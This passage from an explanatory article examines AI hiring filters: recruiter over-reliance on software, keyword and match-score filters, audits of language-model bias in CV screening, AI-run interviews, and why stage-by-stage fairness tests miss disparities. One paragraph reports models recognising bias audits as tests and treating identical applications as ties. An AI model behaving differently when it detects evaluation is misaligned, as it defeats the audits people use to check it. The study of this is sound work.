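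The recruiters behaved much as this predicts. According to Big Think, those with the better software spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker software. They also didn't improve with practice, while the others did. In their summary of the results in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that experienced recruiters gained from the weaker software but did worse than inexperienced ones when using the better software.

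Carelessness by the reviewer could cancel out the gain from a better filter. In the earlier example, the reviewer recognises 90% of the suitable people on the shortlist. If raising the filter's recall from 60% to 80% made that share fall below 67.5%, the process would find fewer suitable people than before.

Collins, though, asks in a subtitle whether the collaboration is better "when the human is asleep at the wheel". It may be if the software alone is more accurate than the person, because an attentive person may then make the result worse by overruling it, as in Donahue and colleagues' model.

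### Criteria and summaries

Software also influences what a reviewer knows about the people on the list. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they made the hiring decisions and that AI did low-level work. But many described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise résumés and interviews.

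A director of recruitment told the researchers that "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". The same director described using Google's Gemini to transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager, pull out its themes and help produce the interview questions and the rubric, with little further work by the team. The team once used a rubric without checking it properly. Nobody noticed that item seven concerned something the interviewers had never asked about, and the mistake distorted the ranking of candidates.

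Other recruiters left more of the judgement to the software. One said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She said she still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it. Another said she didn't need to double-check the applicants her filter removed. A third put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, along with the full transcripts, but he said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

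A summary filters information within a case, just as a shortlist filters cases. A hiring manager who reads that a candidate "has limited experience with large clients" can disagree with the conclusion but may not know that the candidate spent five minutes describing one. The manager could correct the error by opening the transcript but has no particular reason to.

The recruiters' sense of control has some basis. They could override the software, and sometimes its results helped them get past a prejudice of their own. One interviewee had been reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. ChatGPT put the applicant on its shortlist, and the applicant did well on a take-home task and was hired. But the study interviewed only 22 people, all of whom had agreed to talk about their use of AI, and the researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of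 them. The recruiters' accounts also can't show how many decisions would have been different without the software.

The interviews suggest why checking becomes rarer over time. Employers had set targets for using AI, and the large number of AI-written applications left recruiters less time for each one. A junior recruiter worried that she might one day be unable to do her job without ChatGPT. But another recruiter, who used AI tools on the first wave of applicants, still ran her own keyword searches because she found they produced the best candidates.

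### Recruiters who could search for themselves

That habit of searching is central to the best evidence that people can correct a filter. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who suit a vacancy and contact them. Since 2023, its software has first shown the recruiter 100 recommended candidates for each job. The recruiter can go through or skip this list, and can search the whole database either way.

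Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that the recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695. The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely than men to hear about the job.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
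|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' contacts when they skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters' contacts when they checked the list | 0.854 |
| of which chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| of which found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters working with the software produced the most balanced set of contacts overall. They chose a group from the list that was more balanced than its top names, then found an even more balanced group outside it.

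Recruiters chose for each job whether to look at the list, so this isn't a randomised result. Kaya and Bogers say the choice often depended on how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in. Those differences could matter a great deal, because the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care across the 20 most male- or female-dominated job categories. If recruiters checked the list more often for jobs where contacts were already balanced, the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could appear even if the software had no effect. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation.

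A comparison within the same jobs is safer because the choice of jobs can't explain the differences. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the list's top names, 0.791 among the contacts recruiters chose from it and 0.876 among the contacts they found by searching. The researchers suggest that seeing the list first made the later searches fairer, but the rise doesn't prove this. The list may already have included many of the obvious male candidates, so the later searches turned up more women.

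Recruiters may have balanced their choices deliberately, but this would not have been easy, because Jobindex had removed names, photos and gender from its search results in 2021. They would have had to guess gender from people's careers. The researchers think more careful reading produces fairer choices, since the ratio rose at each step from the CVs recruiters saw, to those they clicked on, to those they contacted. They note that recruiters have to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which may be why the ratios moved up and down from month to month.

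The study has other limits. Jobindex rarely learns whom its clients hire, so the results cover which candidates got a message, not which were hired. One of the two researchers works for the company. Jobindex also did not retrain its recommendation model during the 27 months, so the feedback loop could not operate.

### Whether the reviewer can get outside the list

The people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment copied the software's bias, while the Jobindex recruiters reduced it. Any of several differences between the studies could explain part of this contrast. Wilson and colleagues tested members of the public, who had a four-minute limit and saw names that signalled race. The Jobindex study measured gender, and its recruiters were professionals who worked on real jobs and saw CVs without names.

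For a filter, the most important difference is probably which candidates the reviewers could look at. Wilson and colleagues' participants had only five résumés. These included candidates the system hadn't recommended, but participants could not look for better ones or find out what the wider pool was like. The Jobindex recruiters could reach anyone in the database, and they looked at an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted about 23 people.

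Letting reviewers search the whole pool removes the recall ceiling. In the example with 100 suitable people, the filter left out 40, and a reviewer restricted to the shortlist found 54 of the other 60. If the same reviewer also searched the rest of the pool and found a quarter of the 40, the total would be 64, more than a perfect reviewer could have found on the shortlist. An employer could get a similar benefit by sending reviewers some of the rejected files, which is also one way to measure what a filter misses.

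Permission to look beyond the filter's selection is not enough to correct its mistakes. A recruiter with 2,400 applications may be free to open every rejected file but have no time to open any. For the Jobindex recruiters, by contrast, searching the database was normal work before the software arrived. Whether a reviewer looks further, not just whether they could, may also matter when courts and regulators ask whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision.

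The search also has to be independent of the filter. At Jobindex, recruiters searched by keyword and by criteria such as education, location and language skills. The search engine did not use AI to rank the results, so it could turn up people the recommendation model had scored badly. If a vendor used the same model to build the shortlist and rank the search results, recruiters looking for missed candidates would still find them at the bottom.

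## How do recruitment filters choose, and do they choose well?

A recruiter who looks for people outside the shortlist needs some idea of how the software built it. One vacancy may use several filters in turn, such as a targeted advert, an application form, a keyword rule, a match score, a language model and an automated interview.

### Adverts and searches

An online job advert reaches only some of the people who could do the job. The employer chooses a broad audience, and the advertising platform then chooses who in it sees the advert, often by buying the cheapest views. Suppose other advertisers compete for women's attention, so it costs 10 cents to show the advert to a woman and 5 cents to show it to a man. If the platform spends half the budget on each, two men will see the advert for every woman. If it buys only the cheapest views, almost no women will see it, even though the employer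 never mentioned gender. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites Datta and co-authors (2015) and Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) as evidence that algorithms in hiring can put particular groups at a disadvantage. Counts of rejected applicants leave out people who never saw the advert, because they never applied.

When recruiters search a database instead, the software works in steps, as Zhao and Wei describe. It turns the recruiter's request into search criteria, retrieves a limited pool of profiles, removes those that break explicit rules and ranks the rest. Retrieval has to cover the whole database, so it uses fast methods that need little computing power, and slower, better models work only on the profiles it returns. One research system in their review applies its best model to 20 profiles per search. In a database of 200,000 CVs, the fast method alone would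 rule out the other 199,980.

The retrieval step can miss a good candidate for minor reasons. Exact-word search doesn't match synonyms, so a search for "payroll" may not find someone who wrote "wages". Scanning errors and rare job titles can also hide candidates. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens. LinkedIn's engineers described their ranking system in 2017, but Zhao and Wei point out that the engineers gave neither the size of the pool at each stage nor the recall over the complete pool.

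### Knock-out questions and keywords

A knock-out question on an application form covers something the employer treats as essential, such as a licence or the right to work in the country. The software rejects anyone whose answer doesn't match the required one, usually before a person opens the file. This works well if the requirement is real and the answer is clear. Zhao and Wei warn that the software may count a blank answer as a "no", or that someone may turn a preference into an absolute rule without noticing.

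Keyword and rule filters apply the same logic to the CV. A parser (software that turns a document into data) extracts skills, job titles and dates, which the filter checks against a list or uses in a calculation. For example, it finds a career gap by subtracting the end date of one job from the start date of the next.

*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known account of whom such rules leave out. The team, from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed more than 2,250 executives and more than 8,000 people on the margins of work in the United States, Britain and Germany. Over 90% of the employers used recruiting software to make a first cut or ranking of candidates. For high-skill jobs, 88% agreed that the process removed qualified candidates because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skill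 jobs. The people affected include carers, veterans, immigrants, people with disabilities and former prisoners.

The researchers particularly blamed two habits of employers, adding requirements to old job descriptions without removing any and setting software to exclude people instead of finding them. If able applicants each have an 80% chance of meeting any one of five unrelated optional requirements, only about 33% will meet all five. A filter that excludes people with career gaps would reject a nurse who spent two years caring for a parent, whatever her qualifications, while one that searches for a nursing licence and ward experience would find her.

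The survey recorded what employers believed, which is weaker evidence than a count of the qualified people rejected. Employers could have agreed with the statement whether they lost two good applicants a year or two thousand. The estimate of more than 27 million hidden workers in the United States also includes part-timers who want more hours and people who have stopped looking for work, so filters can't explain all of it. Accenture gave the project free support and expertise, and Fuller was a paid member of one of its programmes.

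Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, linked the CVs of 10,765 agents whom a large American insurer hired between 2022 and 2025 to their sales records, to see who reached the insurer's first sales milestone. Of the 3,597 keywords that appeared on enough CVs to test, none predicted success and 30 predicted failure, after a correction for the number of tests. Among agents with insurance experience on their CVs, 28.0% reached the milestone, compared with 33.7% of the others. Among agents who listed a licence, 24.9% reached it, compared with 33.1% of the others.

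The finding that no keyword predicted success is less striking than it sounds, because so many tests required a very strict threshold. A keyword had to produce a result that luck alone would produce less than once in about 72,000 tries. "Weddings" appeared on 74 CVs, and 47% of those agents reached the milestone, but even that result fell well short of the threshold. The results for insurance experience are much firmer because they rest on thousands of agents.

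Even so, these results don't show that experience is a bad sign in an applicant, because the study could follow only people the insurer had hired. Suppose 45% of driven applicants with experience would succeed, compared with 35% of those without it. Among less driven applicants, the rates are 25% and 15%. Three in ten applicants are driven, whether or not they have experience. If managers hire everyone with experience, but hire people without it only if they are driven, 31% of the experienced hires will succeed, compared with 35% of the others. Experience will look harmful among the people hired, even though it raises every applicant's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

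Shafiq writes that the insurer's recruitment team had required insurance experience for years, yet only about a fifth of the hires had it on their CVs. Either managers often ignored the rule or the parser missed a lot of relevant experience.

Shafiq also has a commercial interest, as founder and chief executive of the vendor whose behavioural score the insurer had begun to use. That score did little better than the keywords. Given one agent who reached the milestone and one who did not, it ranked the successful agent higher about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model built from keywords and the source of the application had reached 56% on earlier hires. The study is good evidence that this insurer's usual criteria needed testing, but weak evidence for replacing them with the vendor's score.

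### Match scores

Match scores are meant to handle synonyms. A model converts each job description and each CV into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number represents cooking and the second managing people, and a head chef's job gets (3, 4). A CV with (4, 3) scores 0.96 out of 1, and a CV with (5, 0), all cooking and no management, scores 0.60. A CV with (8, 6) also scores 0.96 because it points in the same direction as (4, 3), even though it has twice as much of both, so similarity to the job description is not the same as ability to do the job.

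The model learns from examples, often past applications, which texts belong together. Training moves the numbers representing a CV and a job closer together if the pair was successful, and pushes them apart for other pairs. Some systems take their bad examples from pairs that nobody has judged, which repeats the mistake of treating a missing click as a rejection.

Developers have some evidence that these systems help recruiters. In a live test that Zhao and Wei describe, a talent search system that also used a language model to interpret job descriptions made clicks about 17% more likely to lead to further action. That suggests recruiters liked the results, but it doesn't show that they hired better people or how many suitable people the search missed.

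### Language models that read CVs

A large language model can judge a CV without training on the employer's past decisions. The employer sends it the job posting, the CV and an instruction, and the model returns a yes or no, a rating or a ranked list. The employer doesn't have to write a keyword list, but the reasons for a rejection are harder to find. Most research has therefore tested these models by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the answer changes.

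In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for real entry-level vacancies to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, passed applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

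An and co-authors (2025) got different results. In an experiment they summarise in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An average for all Black applicants can hide this pattern, because a gain for Black women may cancel a loss for Black men.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the method explained the disagreement. They asked five recent models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. The ratings slightly favoured Black names, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

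They also found a weakness in the usual test. When they gave models four copies of one application under four names and allowed ties, the models ranked all four equal every time. The same happened when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a fairness or bias test. Tests that use near-identical copies are therefore weak evidence of how a model ranks ordinary applicants, who differ in many ways at once.

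To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran also spread the names across applications of different quality. In hiring, the results ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. Being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of a name. An employer could remove most of that advantage by running the ranking several times with the candidates in shuffled order.

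The wording of a job posting may also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. Assertive language in the posting lowered the scores of female candidates, and subtly exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates by a large margin. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect from rewording, but they reworded their instructions to the model, not the job posting. In the six-model study, most of the effect came from explicit labels stating the candidate's group, which few real CVs contain.

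These audits don't show a single direction of bias across AI systems, so an employer would have to test the model, prompt and job posting it uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Most of the audits used invented applicants and let many of them through. Vohra and Ravikiran's models, for example, shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications. But a filter that cuts 2,400 files to forty selects only from the very top scores, where even a tiny difference can change who makes the list.

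### A preference for the model's own writing

Applicants now use the same kind of software as employers. A LinkedIn survey reported by Money Talks News found that 81% of people who looked for work in 2025 used AI to help with CVs and cover letters. This creates a bias unrelated to race or gender.

Xu and colleagues took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common and had seven models write their own versions. When asked to choose between versions, most models chose their own over the human original, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

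The results were less consistent when a model compared its own text with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own versions over those of Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. In practice, the penalty also depends on how many applicants use AI. If nearly every applicant used the employer's model, the advantage would largely disappear, and the few who wrote their own CVs would be penalised.

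Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce models' preference for AI-written CVs over human ones. They either instructed the model to ignore who or what had written the CV or had several models vote. These methods cut the preference by between 17% and 63% across the models. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the exact figures may not carry over.

### The same model, a different procedure

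How an employer uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026; not the Gao and Jiang of the name audit) compared two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of CV and job, a third of them strong matches, a third borderline and a third weak. In the first procedure, the model read both documents once and passed the applicant if the average of two scores reached 0.75.

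In the second procedure, one copy of the model received only the CV and generated answers on the candidate's behalf. Another received only the job posting and generated questions for the first. They exchanged messages for at least three rounds before the applicant could pass. A typical borderline case took eight calls to the model instead of one.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second procedure passed 39% of applications and the first passed 33%. The second added 42 borderline applications but dropped six strong ones, so it did more than lower the bar. The researchers then adjusted the first procedure's cut-off so that both passed similar numbers of borderline applicants, and ran each procedure three times. The single reading passed 43 applicants every time and the conversation passed 36, but only 24 people were on both lists.

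Some selections were also unstable. The researchers later ran the conversation three more times on applicants it had always passed. Of the 36 whom the single reading had also always passed, 34 passed all three new runs, compared with 11 of the other 20. An applicant in the second group might lose an interview just because the software ran on a different day.

Gao and Jiang can't say which procedure chooses better, because the applicants were invented and none were hired. GPT-5.5 also wrote the CVs. But an employer that switched procedures and checked only its overall pass rate would miss most of the change.

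Before any conversation began, the newer procedure also applied an older kind of filter, which rejected every applicant whose CV listed fewer than 10% of the required skills by name. It rejected 203 of the 600 applications, including nine borderline ones that the model never read.

### Interviews run by software

In an AI-run interview, the software asks questions aloud or on screen, transcribes the answers and uses a language model to choose the next question. It may then score the transcript. The recruiter may see only part of the result. Amazon's Connect Talent, launched in September, shows recruiters assessment scores, transcripts and summaries without names, according to Money Talks News. The same report mentions a 2019 investigation which found that HireVue's speech recognition disadvantaged non-white and deaf applicants when assessing their spoken English. Transcription errors can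 also carry over into the score and the summary.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran the largest experiment on AI voice interviews. They studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

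Of every 1,000 applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 97 received an offer, compared with 87 of those assigned to a person. Recruiters had predicted the opposite. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. AI interviews covered more of the planned topics, which may explain the difference. Recruiters also gave AI-interviewed applicants higher marks, mostly by moving low scores up to medium, so some of the extra offers may reflect generosity. Any such generosity did no visible harm, since the extra hires did not leave sooner. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version that the people hired after AI interviews were also no less productive.

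In the experiment, AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

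Most importantly, a person judged each interview. The result supports using AI to collect information about more people, but the study didn't test a system that removes low scorers before a person reviews them.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a filter. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the interview software. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, and others saw only the CV and a keyword-based score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

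The second experiment made the AI interview a required step in a real vacancy with 34,493 applicants. Each group of recruiters could shortlist 35 people. In the group with the AI interview, 19 of the 35 passed the final interview, compared with 12 in the group without it. A gap of seven people could easily be due to chance, and the larger number of applicants in the AI group may explain part of it.

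Three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but in practice did not, so the 30 to 40 minute interview removed about 19,000 people. Aka and colleagues think many of them were less eager to find work, because fewer of them reported a new job five months later. But they also cite an experiment by Avery and co-authors (2026) with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring an AI interview cut the number who continued by about half. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to give up.

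In both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, the final interview measured the quality of the shortlist but could not show how many good candidates the process lost. The interview requirement may have improved the shortlist while increasing the number of good candidates lost.

### Compared with a recruiter in a hurry

When employers don't use these filters, a person still rarely reads every application carefully. In the second experiment, the group without AI interviews had 8,957 applicants for 35 shortlist places. Spending thirty seconds on each would take about 75 hours, so the recruiters probably relied on the keyword-based score, which would mean the experiment compared one filter with another.

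Human screeners also discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. As Gao and colleagues recount, applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 6.0% of applicants interviewed by a person reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI.

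Managers don't necessarily improve on a good test when they overrule it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied companies that gave managers applicants' scores on a job test. According to Aka and colleagues, managers who overrode the scores hired people who left sooner than those the test would have chosen. Length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, but getting it wrong is expensive in jobs with high turnover.

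In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) reports an experiment comparing software with people at the CV stage. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the algorithm overrode the company's experienced screeners. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than those picked by both. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired.

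The gains came mostly from applicants whom the screeners tended to pass over, such as those without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges. The algorithm learned from the company's own past decisions, but Cowgill argues that it could still learn to pick such applicants because the screeners were inconsistent and had given some of them a chance.

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter interviews one of two types of applicant, and the data show only who received an offer. Suppose the stronger type would pass the interview 60% of the time and the weaker type 30%, but a biased recruiter interviews the stronger type only 40% of the time. The stronger type then gets an offer in 24% of cases (0.4 × 0.6) and the weaker type in 18% (0.6 × 0.3), so an algorithm trained on these data learns to prefer the stronger type. If the recruiter interviews the stronger type only 20% of the time, the figures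 become 12% and 24%, and the algorithm copies the bias.

An algorithm can therefore correct a bias that people apply inconsistently, but it will preserve one that they apply almost every time. This may help explain why the supervised model that Li and colleagues tested at another company chose fewer Black and Hispanic interviewees than the recruiters did.

Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by the weight it gives each feature of a CV. If screeners had in effect been taking ten points from applicants without experience, replacing the screeners with an algorithm that takes five will get those applicants more interviews, even though the algorithm looks unfair to them.

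## Why can a filter pass a fairness test and still shut people out?

Most fairness tests compare how often a filter passes members of different groups, so the result depends on which cases the tester counts together. A test can cover one stage of hiring or the whole process, one job or every job a vendor handles. Hardly any test follows a person from one employer to the next. So a filter can pass the published test while the same people, or the same groups, keep being screened out.

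### What the usual tests measure

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who pass a stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. American agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies it to any race, sex or ethnic group. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the employer intended.

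A low ratio can be an accident when few people apply, so testers also check whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. They divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for both groups combined. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, because chance alone produces a z beyond that in either direction about one time in twenty. If the 60% and 45% came from 200 white and 40 Black applicants, z would be 1.75 and the gap would not be statistically significant. With ten times as many applicants in each group, z would be 5.5 and the same gap would be significant.

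The rule is losing its official standing in the United States. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sent the White House a final regulation for review in October 2026 that would withdraw its guidance. The Labor Department has already dropped its own version. Employers can still face claims because their liability comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Vendors' audits also still use the ratio.

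Equal opportunity is a different standard that requires equal recall, meaning that suitable people in every group have the same chance of passing. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 40 of them suitable, and a filter passes 40 people from each. In the first group 32 of those who pass are suitable, and in the second only 16 are. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a suitable person in the second group is half as likely to pass as one in the first.

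A filter can also meet the equal opportunity standard and fail the four-fifths rule. If 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second were suitable, a filter that passed 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else would have an impact ratio of only 0.4. Employers can rarely check equal opportunity, because they don't learn how the people they rejected would have done. The four-fifths rule needs only a count of who applied and who passed, which helps explain why audits rely on it.

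### Two passes that make a fail

Selection rates and impact ratios both multiply from stage to stage. In this invented example, a filter and then an interview narrow two groups of 1,000 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the filter | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 425 of 1,000 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview | 100 of 500 (20%) | 72 of 425 (17%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 0.72 |

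The filter's vendor and the interview team can each report a pass even when the hiring process as a whole fails, because the ratios between groups' selection rates multiply across stages. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, two stages with equal ratios each need about 0.89, and three each need about 0.93.

A later stage can also mask a disparity created by an earlier one. If group B passes the filter at 0.7 times group A's rate and then passes the interview at 1.2 times group A's rate, the overall ratio is 0.84. That could easily happen because only the strongest members of group B got through the filter. The final figures look acceptable, but the filter has removed people who would have done well at interview. The federal guidelines let agencies examine single components only in particular circumstances, although the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that rejected applicants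 can challenge a single stage.

A process with several stages can also fall short of equal opportunity even when each stage comes close to it. *Fair Pipelines* (2017), by Bower and co-authors, shows this for decisions made in sequence, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. It also identifies conditions under which the whole process does come close.

One cause is that the filter's mistakes can overlap with the interview's more in one group than in another. Suppose each group has 100 suitable people, and the filter and the interview would each recognise 80 of them if tested on everyone. In group A, both stages miss the same 20 people, so 80 get through. In group B, the filter misses 20 and the interview would miss a different 20, so 60 get through. Each stage has a recall of 80% for both groups when tested alone, but a suitable person in group B is only three quarters as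 likely to get through both stages as one in group A.

Testing the interview only on people who passed the filter would reveal this gap, since the interview recognises all 80 of those in group A but only 60 of the 80 in group B. But the employer has to repeat the test whenever the filter changes, even if the interview stays the same.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan found a harder problem in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020). They studied individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, in decisions that depend on who else is still in the running. For example, a filter might give two equally good applicants, Ana and Bea, each a 50% chance of a place on a list of five, from which the manager always hires the strongest person. If the other four are always weaker than Ana when she makes the list, and someone is always stronger than Bea when she does, Ana has a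 50% chance of being hired and Bea has none.

Ana gets the job half the time and Bea never does. Someone auditing the filter would find that both women had the same chance of passing it, and someone auditing the manager would find that the same rule applied to everybody. The three researchers proved that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that auditing each stage separately can miss it. They propose designing the stages with some knowledge of each other, while leaving the later one room to change. An employer therefore needs to know who else is on the shortlist with each applicant, as well as the filter's pass rates.

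### The price of fairness at every stage

An employer might respond by requiring equal treatment at every stage (local fairness) as well as in the final result (global fairness). *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov et al., 2019) measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring local fairness when global fairness would be enough.

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, with 20 suitable people in each, and the employer can interview 60 people. The interviews are perfect, but the CV filter works less well for group B, perhaps because its members have less conventional careers. The filter's top 20 applicants from group A include 15 suitable people, and its top 30 include 18. Its top 30 from group B include 12, and its top 40 include 15.

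If the employer must shortlist and hire equal numbers from each group, it interviews 30 people from each and hires 12 from each, or 24 in total. If only the hires must be equal, it can interview 20 people from group A and 40 from group B and hire 15 from each, or 30 in total. Requiring equal shortlists therefore means six fewer suitable people are hired, three of them from the group the requirement was meant to protect.

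In Emelianov and co-authors' experiments, the loss from requiring fairness was generally smaller when the selector knew people's group from the first stage. American employers can make little use of this result, since federal law forbids different cut-offs by race on employment tests. They could instead look for a filter that assesses group B's files more accurately, which would reduce the loss without any adjustment by group.

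### Job by job at pymetrics

A vendor that screens for many employers also has to choose whether to test each job separately or all of them together. The pymetrics records described at the start, which cover 156 employers, can be used to compare the two approaches.

The pooled results pass the fairness test comfortably. Bommasani and colleagues calculated selection rates of 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants, so the lowest rate is 90% of the highest. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar finding.

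BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports the same result under New York City's law on hiring software. Pymetrics did the calculations using applications from 2022, and BABL AI reviewed them. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall result was "PASS". There were so many applicants that chance can't explain the gaps. The difference between White and Asian applicants is about 26 times its standard error, but it passes because the ratio is above 0.8. BABL AI did not certify the model as free of bias, and the calculations left out about 200,000 people whose gender and race were unknown.

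Nobody applies to the pool, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 420 of 600 (70%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.17 |
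| Finance job | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.97 |

The pooled ratio of 0.97 doesn't show how Black applicants fared for the finance job. American guidance also judged adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated their analysis for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

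Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those 82 positions received almost 40,000 applications from Black applicants, which was 25.87% of all their applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI describes the 26% as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of their applications.

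If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. Dividing by the number of applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. The pooled gap of under six points hid these much larger gaps in particular jobs.

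Among positions with enough data, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical jobs but only 3.1% of sales jobs. Grouping jobs by occupation hid most of this adverse impact. The average ratio for Black applicants to computing jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Only architecture and engineering, with eight positions for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants, fell below 0.8 as a group.

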